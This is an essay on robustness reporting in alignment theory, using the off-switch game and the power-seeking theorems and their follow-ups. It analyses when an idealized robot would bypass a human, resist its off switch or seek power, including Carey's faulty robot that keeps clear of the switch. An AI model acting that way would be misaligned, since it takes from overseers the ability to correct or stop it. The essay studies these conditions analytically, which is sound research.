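# Why theoretical alignment papers seldom report how fragile their results are

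## What a robustness statement says, and why authors might leave it out

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want from them. Much of it is experimental, meaning that researchers train a system, test it and report what it did. A smaller part is theoretical. A researcher defines a simplified mathematical setting, called an *idealized model*, and proves what an agent in that setting would do. The model might include a perfectly rational human, for example, or a decision process with finitely many states. No real person or machine matches the model exactly, but researchers hope the conclusion will still apply to real ones.

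Whether a theorem's conclusion holds outside its model depends partly on how much it relies on the model's simplifications. Some conclusions barely change when an assumption is weakened slightly, while others fail immediately. A *robustness statement* names an assumption and describes how far the conclusion still holds when that assumption is weakened. A *fragility statement* is a robustness statement reporting that a small or plausible change to an assumption is enough to make the conclusion fail.

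Papers in alignment theory may seldom include either, but that needs checking against the literature. One of the field's best-known small models is a good place to start because it is simple enough to work through by hand and does not fit the suspicion very well.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a person turn it off. Their model has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering some action. The human knows how much the action is worth to her; the robot has only a probability distribution over that value, which the paper writes as U_a. The robot moves first and has three options:

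- It can act at once, bypassing the human. The result is worth U_a.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it proceed (worth U_a) or presses the off switch (worth 0).

The robot aims to maximize value for the human, so the two players have no conflict of interest, and they differ only in what they know.

The central theorem assumes a rational human, meaning one who lets the action proceed when U_a is zero or more and presses the switch otherwise. Waiting is then never worse than the robot's other two options, whatever the robot believes about U_a, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is worth taking, and learning this without a penalty cannot lower the expected value of its best available choice.

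In symbols, let π(U_a) be the probability that the human lets an action of value U_a proceed. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0},

that is, the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of the two alternatives. The theorem shows that Δ is at least zero when the human is rational.

### Assumptions, limitations and sensitivity

An author can disclose three quite different things about a result like this one, and readers easily run them together.

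An author can list the assumptions. A theorem automatically states them in its "if" clause, as in "*if* the human follows a rational policy, then the robot's incentive to wait is non-negative." These assumptions are also *scope conditions*, the conditions that a setting must meet for the theorem to apply to it. In a setting that doesn't meet them, the conclusion might still hold or might fail badly, and neither the theorem nor the list of assumptions shows which.

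An author can also admit limitations in general terms, such as "The model has one human and one decision." Many papers now collect such remarks in a Limitations section. From them, a reader learns that the model differs from the world, but not how much the difference matters.

Lastly, an author can report *assumption sensitivity*, which is how much the conclusion changes when an assumption changes. This takes extra work because the author has to calculate or prove something about a setting that the theorem excludes. Of the three disclosures, only this one lets a reader judge whether the result is useful for a human who is nearly rational.

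The machine learning conference NeurIPS separates these in the checklist that authors must attach to their 2026 submissions. One question is whether each theoretical result comes with its full set of assumptions and a complete proof, and another is whether the paper discusses limitations. Sensitivity has no separate question, but in the guidance under the limitations question, NeurIPS tells authors to point out strong assumptions "and how robust the results are to violations of these assumptions", with noiseless settings among its examples. NeurIPS already made this request in its 2021 checklist. As the questions are worded, an author could answer yes to both without writing a robustness statement.

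Philosophers of science call the work behind such statements robustness analysis. The handbook chapter *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes it as varying features of a model and checking which implications stay the same. It distinguishes varying the numbers in a model (parameter analysis), removing or replacing its assumptions (structural analysis) and rebuilding the model in another formalism (representational analysis). In the off-switch game, raising the human's error rate from zero is a parameter change. Letting the human see only part of the situation is a structural change, which *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) explores. Replacing the equations with a simulation of many interacting agents would be a representational change.

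The chapter also distinguishes tractability assumptions from substantial ones, a distinction taken from work on economic models. Modellers adopt tractability assumptions to make the mathematics manageable. A typical example is a bell-shaped distribution for the robot's beliefs. Substantial assumptions are claims about how the world works, such as the claim that people mostly recognize what is good for them. A theorem that fails without the bell-shaped distribution may be an artefact of the algebra. If it fails when people make more mistakes, the reader has learned that she needs to find out how often people make them.

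The same chapter offers two cautions. A result that survives many changes can still be false of the world, because all the variants may share a mistaken assumption that nobody thought to vary. A negative finding is also often worth having. Houkes and colleagues describe researchers who modelled scientific communities and failed to reproduce an earlier result in a new framework. The failure helped them identify the assumptions responsible, and so the kind of community to which the earlier result applied. A fragility statement can likewise make a theorem's claim narrower and easier to apply correctly.

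### How much human error the result can bear

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Switching off yields 0. Deferring to a perfectly rational human is best, as the theorem requires. It yields 6 on average, because she allows the action when it is good (0.6 × 10) and stops it when it is bad.

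Now let the human err with probability e in either direction, so that she sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes waves through a bad one. Deferring then yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring beats acting, which is worth 2, only while e is below 0.4. At e = 0.5 the human's choice is no better than a coin toss, so deferring is worth 1 and the robot does better to ignore her.

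The threshold depends on the robot's confidence. If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, acting yields 8 on average and deferring yields 9 − 10e, so deferring is better only while e is below 0.1.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Deferring beats acting while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
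| 0.75 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

The same pattern holds whenever the stakes are equal. If the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is worth more when e is less than 1 − p, which is the chance that the robot makes a mistake by acting. So the robot defers as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

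If the human is rational, waiting is never a mistake, *whatever the robot believes*. But if the human has any fixed error rate above zero, a robot with these stakes prefers to act once it is confident enough. The theorem's guarantee over all beliefs therefore fails, though a fairly uncertain robot still prefers to wait even if the human errs often. Whether the result counts as robust or fragile depends on which of these two claims the reader has in mind.

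The direction of the errors matters too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a human who makes the right choice with a fixed probability, which can differ between good and bad actions. (The theorem as printed has one probability swapped for its complement, so the expected values in the proof are the ones to use.) In the 0.6 case, if a nervous human blocks every bad action but also some good ones, deferring to her beats acting as long as she blocks fewer than two thirds of the good ones. If a lax human approves every good action and some bad ones, deferring to her beats acting unless she approves every bad one, in which case the robot does equally well either way.

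Unequal stakes shift the threshold again. If the chance of +10 stays at 0.9 but the bad outcome becomes −50, acting is worth 4 and deferring is worth 9 − 14e. The human can then err in up to about 36 per cent of cases before the robot prefers to act, compared with 10 per cent when the stakes were equal. A confident robot therefore has more reason to consult a fallible human when the rare failure is large.

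None of this is difficult, and the gist fits in a few lines. A robustness statement for the theorem could have read:

The theorem assumes a human who never errs. Suppose instead that she errs at a fixed rate in both directions, and that the action would do as much good if it is right as harm if it is wrong. The robot then defers only while her error rate is lower than the probability that its own best guess is wrong. A robot that is 60 per cent sure defers if she errs in less than 40 per cent of cases. For one that is 99 per cent sure, the limit is 1 per cent, and one that is certain does not defer if she errs at all.

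### What the original paper reports about human error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues came closer to writing that paragraph than one might expect. Their introduction qualifies the main result with the phrase "provided H is not too irrational", where H is the human. Just after the theorem, they prove that a robot certain of the action's value will defer only to a perfectly rational human, which is the last clause of the statement above. They then devote a section to human mistakes, and concede at its start that perfect rationality is a strong assumption and untenable in many situations. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the toddler's reach.

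The analysis in that section uses a particular kind of error. The human lets the action proceed with probability

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a / β)),

where β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her choices approach coin tosses. The robot's belief about U_a follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Under these assumptions the incentive to wait becomes

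Δ = σ² · E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's approval rises with the value of the action, a rough measure of her rationality, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Δ rises with the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. It falls with the loss from being overruled, which grows as the robot's expectation moves away from zero. The paper plots the boundary at which the robot stops deferring for several values of μ, which is a robustness analysis.

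Its weak point is the choice of error model. In the worked example with stakes of ±10, the formula gives the same error rate in both directions, so the error thresholds convert directly to values of β, with 40 per cent corresponding to about 24.7 and 10 per cent to about 4.6. But if the stakes rise to ±100 and β stays at 24.7, the error rate drops from 40 per cent to under 2 per cent. The paper says openly that people in this model make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. With a fixed error rate, multiplying all the stakes by ten changes nothing. A supervisor who finds an AI system's most consequential plans the hardest to evaluate would presumably err *more* as the stakes rise, which no value of β can represent.

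The paper doesn't vary that choice or the bell-shaped belief. Wängberg and colleagues object that neither assumption is typically realistic, and their analysis drops both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do name a limitation in their conclusion, which is that the robot learns what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. They also list model misspecification as future work.

So the off-switch paper lists its assumptions, states a limitation and reports sensitivity to the assumption that matters most, though only for one form of error and one form of belief. This shows that alignment theorists do sometimes report such things. But the paper's abstract recommends making machines uncertain about their objectives and doesn't add any condition about human error. It mentions perfect rationality only as the exception under which a robot that takes its reward function for granted would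 leave the switch alone. Someone who read only the abstract would think the result was stronger than it is.

### Where the work appears, and what might discourage the statement

Alignment theory reaches readers by several routes, and the same result may take more than one. At conferences, referees read papers and decide which to accept. Workshops tend to be more lenient, and the NeurIPS 2026 reviewing guidelines describe workshop submissions as a place for ideas that are still in progress or only partly supported. Researchers can also release a preprint, a manuscript made public without waiting for acceptance. In *forum publication*, they post the work on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, two discussion sites where readers comment and no referee has to approve. The organizers of ILIAD, an alignment conference, reported in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) that researchers still do much of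 the abstract and long-term work on those two sites or in informal exchanges, because the organizers think it lacks a good home in academic venues. Commenters on the forums do discuss assumptions; one exchange under *Why Theorems*, a post defending the practice of proving theorems about alignment, concerns theorems whose assumptions hold only imperfectly in the real world.

An author who reports a robustness result loses something, such as page space, time or a reviewer's goodwill, and the loss differs by route. There are four suspected incentives to leave the result out.

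- Conference papers compete on novelty within a fixed length: NeurIPS allows nine pages, calls appendices optional reading for reviewers, and in its guidelines for theory papers has referees weigh the appropriateness of assumptions against the novelty of the result.
- On a forum, nobody can hold a post back until it includes a robustness statement, so the statement appears only if the author volunteers it or a commenter insists.
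- Admitting that a result is narrow may cost the author standing, a worry that NeurIPS takes seriously enough to tell authors that it will instruct reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations.
- A theorem that people cite in public arguments about AI risk sounds stronger without its conditions, and an author who cares about the argument has a reason not to dwell on them.

These are hypotheses about motive, but the author may also not know how fragile the result is. Houkes and colleagues point out that without a tractable version of the altered model, it can be impossible to work out what changing an assumption does. In the off-switch game, this calculation takes a few lines. For a theorem about long sequences of decisions, a version with weaker assumptions might be harder to prove than the original. The paper would then lack a robustness statement whether the author had tried and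 failed to prove one or had preferred not to look.

No one appears to have published a count of robustness statements in alignment theory, so how often they are missing is also unknown. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports a hand-scored study of 94 influential alignment papers, but it scored their philosophical view of value, and the four papers that seeded the sample are about training language models and other systems on human feedback. The largest related count, *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026), comes from natural language processing. It used a language model to help classify the contents of 16,067 Limitations sections from two conference series, and left out any limitation discussed elsewhere in a paper. A similar count in alignment theory would miss the off-switch paper, which has no Limitations section and analyzes human error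 in the body of the text.

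## A documented case: the scope conditions of the power-seeking theorems

Even a good count would show only how often authors omit robustness statements, not why. One way to learn why is to find an author who was asked. In 2021 a reader on the alignment forums pressed Alex Turner, a researcher at Oregon State University, about conditions that his paper on power-seeking did not spell out in plain language. Turner answered publicly and at length, and has since changed his mind about what the work is good for.

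In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, published at NeurIPS, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to turn an old argument about advanced AI into theorems. The argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has plenty of resources, so systems with quite different goals might all resist shutdown.

### Why more options tend to win

Their idealized model is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. Some of the results cover agents that discount future rewards, but the one that caused the trouble covers agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on where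 the agent ends up, because any finite stretch of reward along the way adds nothing to it. The agent may end up staying in one state forever or looping through several, and both count as cycles.

Suppose the agent can go left, which leads to state A, or right, which lets it choose between states B and C. It then stays forever in the state it reaches. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three states in six ways.

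| Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Best first move | Best first move after A and B trade rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left | right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left | right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right | left |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right | left |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right | right |

Swapping the rewards of A and B turns every version that favours left into one that favours right. The remaining two versions favour right before and after the swap, so four versions favour right and two favour left. The count is the same for any three different rewards, and it requires no assumption about how likely each reward is.

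Turner and colleagues generalize this trick. Let D and D′ be two sets of cycles that the agent can reach. D contains a copy of D′ if swapping some states for others turns D′ into a part of D, as swapping A and B turns {A} into a part of {B, C}. The permutations of a reward function are the versions in which the same rewards go to different states. Turner and colleagues prove that if D contains a copy of D′, then for any reward function, at least as many permutations favour ending up in D over D′ as favour D′ over D, provided that the cycles in D and D′ share no states with the remaining cycles that could be uniquely best. This comparison of permutations is what the paper means by "most reward functions".

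A corollary implies that an agent that maximizes average reward will tend to avoid shutdown. If the agent can stay forever in any of several states, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in another. Shutdown is only one of these states, and the agent can't leave it.

The count weights every permutation equally, but Turner and colleagues admit in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some than others. Designers, for example, usually try to choose a good reward function. Turner and colleagues respond that permutations that don't encourage bad behaviour may still be hard to find, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

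### The condition that the two sets be separate

The theorem compares destinations, but readers usually want to know what the agent will do. In the forum exchange, Turner gave a rule for drawing conclusions about actions from destinations, based on the cycles the agent can still reach after each of two actions. If the first set of cycles resembles part of the second, and the two sets share no cycles, then the second action tends to be optimal and to seek power.

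In these theorems, the POWER of a state is the reward per step that an agent can expect by acting optimally from there on, averaged over the reward functions it might have. For example, rewards might be drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, for an agent that cares only about the long run. If the agent can choose among n places to stay, the state it starts from has a POWER of n/(n + 1), the expected maximum of n draws. POWER is then 1/2 with one place to stay, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

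The scope condition at issue is the second half of Turner's rule, which requires the sets to be disjoint. Shutdown meets it almost automatically, since nothing else is reachable afterwards. A running system can usually still shut down later, so the sets can overlap in that one state, but the corollary allows for this. Other choices often don't meet the condition. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Turner, 2019), a forum post explaining the theorems, gives the example of someone who has to reach a random point on Earth. She will probably do well to drive to the airport first, unless she owns a private jet that can take off from anywhere, because the airport then adds no destinations that she couldn't reach without it.

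### The one-way street

Turner's critic in the exchange was the commenter Ofer, evidently the Ofer Givoli whom Turner thanks for feedback in the acknowledgements of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. Ofer described a car on a one-way street. At each point the car can stop for good or move on, but it can never go back. The last point is equivalent to shutdown.

The difficulty appears with four states, each given an independent random reward from the same continuous distribution. An agent that maximizes average reward will go to the best state it can still reach and stay there. It should stay at the first state only if that state is the best of the four, which has probability 1/4. With probability 3/4 it should move on, which permanently gives up an option.

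| Current state | Places it can still end up | POWER with uniform rewards | Probability that staying is optimal | Probability that moving on is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 (shutdown) | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | none |

So the action that keeps the most options open is the wrong one for most reward functions, and for a larger share of them as the street gets longer. With 100 states, staying at the first is optimal with a probability of only 1 per cent, although the POWER lost by moving on shrinks to about 0.0001.

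The theorem doesn't apply here, so this case doesn't show that it is wrong. A car that waits at state 1 can end up at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a car that moves on can end up at 2, 3 or 4. Because both choices can lead to 2, 3 or 4, a car headed for one of those states gains nothing by keeping state 1 available, and waiting only delays its arrival. At a real fork, the larger branch has an advantage because choosing one branch rules out the other.

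Turner replied that the street illustrated his theory. State 1 has more POWER, yet optimal policies tend to leave it, so the example shows that optimal policies don't always tend toward states with more POWER. He also pointed out that most optimal policies still avoid the last state. In the four-state version, they do so with probability 3/4. Both men were right about the mathematics. Agents in this street tend to avoid shutdown, consistent with the paper's corollary, but at the first two states they tend to give up power, which a reader of the title wouldn't expect.

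The paper already contained a similar example, in which an agent can go north or north-east. Every long-run outcome worth having after going north-east is also available after going north, and north has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, and north with probability 1/3. Turner and colleagues introduce the example by warning that it would be wrong to think optimal policies seek power by definition. In the terms used so far, this is a fragility statement, though it appears in an appendix.

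### A ghost that moves at random

Givoli's second counterexample concerns a different condition. Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with the video game Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules, discard its score and let the reward function vary. In the position they show, going left kills the player immediately. Each death leads to a "game over" state that shows the final position of everything on the board, and they conclude that optimal policies tend not to go left.

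If at least one ghost always moves at random, dying immediately still leads with certainty to one particular final screen, but a player who survives can't be certain of reaching any particular one, because it depends on where the ghost is. The formal version of a cycle is a list of the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. The list for immediate death has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, while every list available to the survivor has fractions spread over several states. Swapping states only reorders the entries of a list, so it can't turn a 1 into fractions. The survivor's options therefore contain no copy of immediate death, and the theorem doesn't apply. Givoli added that in the real game, as far as he could find from a quick search, ghosts move at random only while they can't kill the player. He asked Turner for an environment with randomness at every step to which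 the main claim did apply.

Losing a theorem is not the same as losing its conclusion, so it is worth working out how much the randomness matters. Go back to the choice between A on the left and B or C on the right. Suppose that a player who aims for B or C lands on the other one with probability e, where e is at most one half. With independent rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the larger of two rewards averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3. The probability that right is optimal is then

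(1 − e) · 2/3 + e · 1/3 = (2 − e)/3.

The average tendency falls gradually from 2/3 when there is no randomness to 1/2 when aiming makes no difference, so a small amount of noise reduces it only slightly.

However, the theorem covered the permutations of *every* reward function, not just an average. One such function gives 1 to two of the states and 0 to the third. In two of its three versions, A has a reward of 1, while one of B and C has 1 and the other has 0. Going left is then worth 1 and going right is worth 1 − e, so most versions of this reward function favour going left, however small e is. Human error likewise broke the off-switch theorem's guarantee but not the usual tendency.

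Turner and colleagues partly acknowledge this in the preprint's discussion section. They concede that irregular randomness can make the theorem's similarity requirement hard to meet, and they hope for future work on "almost similar" sets. The preprint's Pac-Man passage does not include this qualification.

An earlier round of the debate had revealed a third kind of sensitivity, to how the world is described. Givoli proposed adding to every state a record of all the actions taken so far. The record has no effect on what happens, but it means that no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. If the agent always has the same number of actions, each action then opens up as many futures as any other. Turner agreed that most goals over these enlarged states would favour no particular kind of action, but he answered that the goals people give to machines have more structure and would mostly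 not depend on the record. This seems right, but it means that the conclusion depends on a judgement about which reward functions are worth counting, which the permutation argument cannot provide.

### What Turner said about the omission

Givoli began the exchange about the street by advising people not to cite the paper as a formal proof of a core alignment argument. He thought its title could give the impression that it was one. Turner still agreed with the advice, but he thought it had been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different, and no longer needed repeating. By then he had put far more care into hedging his claims than he could recall seeing in most other work. "At some point, you're hedging too much," he wrote, and he said he would do no more of it unless someone showed him a specific and blatant oversight.

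Givoli then asked which condition the one-way street violated. He had counted about 19 non-trivial definitions in the paper and wanted a reasonably simple description of the environments its main claim covered, and a reason to care about that set. Turner stated the rule about disjoint sets, acknowledged that the paper did not contain it and agreed that this needed fixing. He explained that he had focused on survival because it meets the condition automatically, so he had not needed to use "limited page space" on the condition's nuances.

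Quoting Turner's remark about hedging without context would be unfair, because he made it before Givoli had got him to see the missing rule, and he accepted the criticism once he saw it. He also had a fair defence against the general charge, because he and his colleagues write in their introduction that they make no claims about when power-seeking by real AI systems could become plausible, and that applying the theory to learned behaviour needs further work. In the conclusion they caution that many real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that the results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

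These are limitations in the general sense, but the surrounding text suggests that the results apply more broadly. Turner and colleagues infer that agents maximizing average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible." In the next paragraph, they note that the results cover only optimal policies in finite models, then immediately say they expect the key conclusions to generalize. That expectation does not establish what happens when an assumption fails.

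They did produce such a finding for one assumption, that the agent acts optimally. Another appendix describes an agent that can go to either of two rooms, each with an enormous number of actions. In the left room, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In the right room, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. An optimal agent has more power on the right, where it can choose among three outcomes. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare ones, so in practice it has two outcomes on the left and one on the right, which reverses the ranking. Readers who doubt that real systems act optimally would want to know this, but it appears only after the references.

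Turner seems to have thought appendices were the natural place for such material. In a comment on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, written about a year after the post, he says that the main paper was nine pages long and that he used another three and a half pages of appendix to cover nuances in the definition of power-seeking.

### The corrections that followed

The preprint of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) went through ten versions between December 2019 and January 2023, so some of the changes are visible. One text from 2021, still marked as under review, contains the rule that Turner had agreed was missing. In three sentences, Turner and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a fork in the road where two actions lead to disjoint sets of cycles, and they say which theorems then apply. They add that such forks seem reasonably common wherever actions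 are irreversible.

In a smaller change, the later text adds the word "immediately" to a claim about a vase. Givoli had quoted the original claim in the debate, which was that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase in a room. He objected that swapping "broken" and "intact" turns every reward function that prefers an intact vase into one that prefers a broken one, so in the long run neither preference should be more common. Turner conceded that he had underspecified the claim and had meant that most agents would not break the vase *immediately*. The two didn't settle whether even this was right for an agent that cares mostly about the distant future.

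The abstract changed too. In the version under review, Turner and colleagues attributed the tendency towards larger sets of final states to agents whose discount rate is "sufficiently close to 1". This went slightly beyond what the paper had proved about when such behaviour is optimal, and they left the link between discount rates near 1 and average reward to future work. The proceedings abstract limits the claim to agents "maximizing average reward", which matches the theorem. It is not recorded whether a referee, Givoli or the authors' own rereading prompted the change.

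Turner's assumptions also became weaker over time. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* says in a July 2021 note that the theorems no longer require rewards to be independent and identically distributed, as the version explained in the post did. The post originally said that without this assumption there could be silly situations in which only candy is ever rewarded. The permutation argument made it possible to drop the assumption, and dropping it is the kind of robustness work that adds to a paper's novelty.

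Later corrections were more drastic and had little to do with overlapping cycles. In May 2023 Turner put a note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still thought the post beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gave a cripplingly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. The theorems describe an agent that aims at reward, but Turner had come to believe that training, which uses reward as a signal to change the system, need not produce such an agent. He directed readers to a later essay of his on that point, and to his follow-up paper with Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which drops the requirement of optimality.

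He also added disclaimers about reward to the preprint of the original paper, presumably in January 2023, since *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* has no other listed revision after December 2021. The proceedings version, from 2021, predates both the disclaimers and the note. Someone who compares only the abstracts will not notice any correction. They are identical except that the agents pursue "their objectives" in the January 2023 revision and "the objectives we specify for them" in the proceedings. Neither abstract mentions disjoint sets or the doubt about what trained systems aim at. The proceedings, the revised preprint and the forum post therefore give three different impressions of the same theorems, and the forum post, the least formal of the three, contains the strongest warning.

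### What one case reveals about motives

Page limits have the best direct support of the four suspected incentives, because Turner named limited space as a reason without being prompted. But his explanation is a single sentence, written afterward to a critic, and the three sentences about the fork show that the basic rule did not need much room. A full account of when real environments meet the condition would have needed much more. Limited space may explain why Turner chose the case that required the least explanation, and perhaps also why the reversals went into appendices.

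Turner may not have noticed that a plain description of the conditions was missing. He told Givoli that whenever he imagined a new environment, he could almost always reason about it with his theorems, apart from problems he had already flagged. An author who has worked with a set of conditions for a year or two knows where they hold and can forget that readers don't. Even without any incentive to omit the description, this would produce the kind of paper Givoli complained about, which states its formal assumptions completely but doesn't explain in plain language what they cover.

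Fear for his reputation fits the record less well. Turner publicly conceded that the rule was missing within a few comments, and his 2023 note is harsher than anything Givoli had written. But admitting a weakness is probably easier once a paper has been accepted and its author has moved on to other ideas, so the later candour is weak evidence of how he felt while the paper was under review. The title and the sentence about deactivation make the result sound broad, which could suggest advocacy. But an author who sincerely expected the theorems to generalize would have written both the same way, and nothing Turner said in the exchange distinguishes between the two explanations.

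Ignorance is a better explanation for the largest omission. Turner's theorems assume an agent that optimizes reward, and he later came to think that this assumption made the work irrelevant. Givoli's main counterexamples, the street and the random ghost, share the assumption, and the two argued in detail about a theorem's conditions without questioning it. Turner could hardly have reported a sensitivity he had not yet recognized.

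The case is also unusual, which limits what one can infer from it. It is on record because Givoli persisted in counting definitions and constructing counterexamples, and because Turner kept answering. An author would leave no record of his reasons if he omitted a condition and no such reader questioned him, or if he knew about a weakness and decided not to mention it.

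## Who publishes the fragility: follow-up papers on idealized models

Givoli had to press Turner for a rule that the power-seeking paper had left out, but a critic or the original author can also weaken an assumption and publish the result in a later paper. If researchers often do this, they do report fragility, but in follow-up papers, and a reader who checks only the original papers will underestimate how often they report it.

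### Eight years of tests on one small game

Researchers kept returning to the off-switch game for more than eight years. The original team published the earliest test six months after the preprint. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked what happens if the robot's model of the human is wrong. In their version, the human gives a series of orders, and the robot uses them to estimate how much she cares about different features of its actions. It then takes the action that is best according to that estimate, even if she ordered something else.

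"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares two ways for a robot to estimate a person's preferences from her orders. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the preferences that would make her orders most probable. A Bayesian robot combines the orders with its prior beliefs, and it performs best if its model is right. But it is more fragile when both robots misjudge how often she errs. The orders only reveal her preferences relative to her error level, so a wrong error level multiplies all of the maximum-likelihood robot's estimates by the same number. Its ranking of actions doesn't change, so neither does its behaviour. The Bayesian robot may behave differently, because the assumed error level determines how much weight it gives her orders against its prior.

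Neither robot is safe from a worse mistake, which is having a model that leaves out things the human cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, a maximum-likelihood robot with such a model obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot obey the first ten orders regardless, check whether the orders fit its model, and keep obeying if they don't.

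Four months later the safeguard had a counterexample too. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagined a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the check and then does harm indefinitely. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns what a human wants by interacting with her.)

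Carey's main example is a programming slip. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a plus sign has replaced a minus sign, so the −50 looks like +54 and the robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The −50 outcome occurs 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other case yielded the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no reason to respect it. Programming the robot to obey the switch unconditionally helps until the robot finds a route on which nobody can press it. Carey explains that the earlier theorems assume the robot's beliefs about the human's preferences are correct, an assumption this bug violates.

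The next test on this list appeared another five years later, on the Alignment Forum. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, relaxed three assumptions in turn: that the game has one round, that the human is rational and that asking her carries no penalty. ("Corrigibility" is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.) In a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, a human who presses the off switch after the first proposal has told the robot only that the first action is bad. The robot stays on because the second action might turn out well in the 99 rounds left. They then repaired the result by letting her answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut off".

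Even in the one-round game, whether the robot defers depends on how much asking lowers the payoff. In the earlier example with stakes of ±10, a robot that is 90 per cent sure gains 1 by deferring to a human who never errs, so it won't ask if asking lowers the payoff by more than 1. At 99 per cent, the limit is 0.1. Freedman and Gleave point out that people might prefer such a robot to one that asks permission before picking up each mug. They also suspect that corrigibility may "fail gracefully", since the disobedient robots in their examples mostly pause or act cautiously.

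*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. Its main example uses only four numbers. In it, a human wants some files deleted. She knows whether her computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the robot knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

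| Operating system (only the human knows) | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the code does harm on average, and to agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, because it runs the code in the one good case that she would have blocked. The robot therefore does better by bypassing the human half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

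*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also contains a positive result. The robot can always defer without loss if the human's observations include everything relevant in the robot's, even when neither of them knows everything. But Garber and colleagues prove that telling the human more, or the robot less, can make the robot defer less.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, approached the game as a philosopher. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

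0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. For a robot equally sure of itself in the ±10 example, the limit was 10 per cent. Here it is much lower because a good booking is worth 45 on average and a bad one costs only 5, so Rob's main worry is a mistaken refusal.

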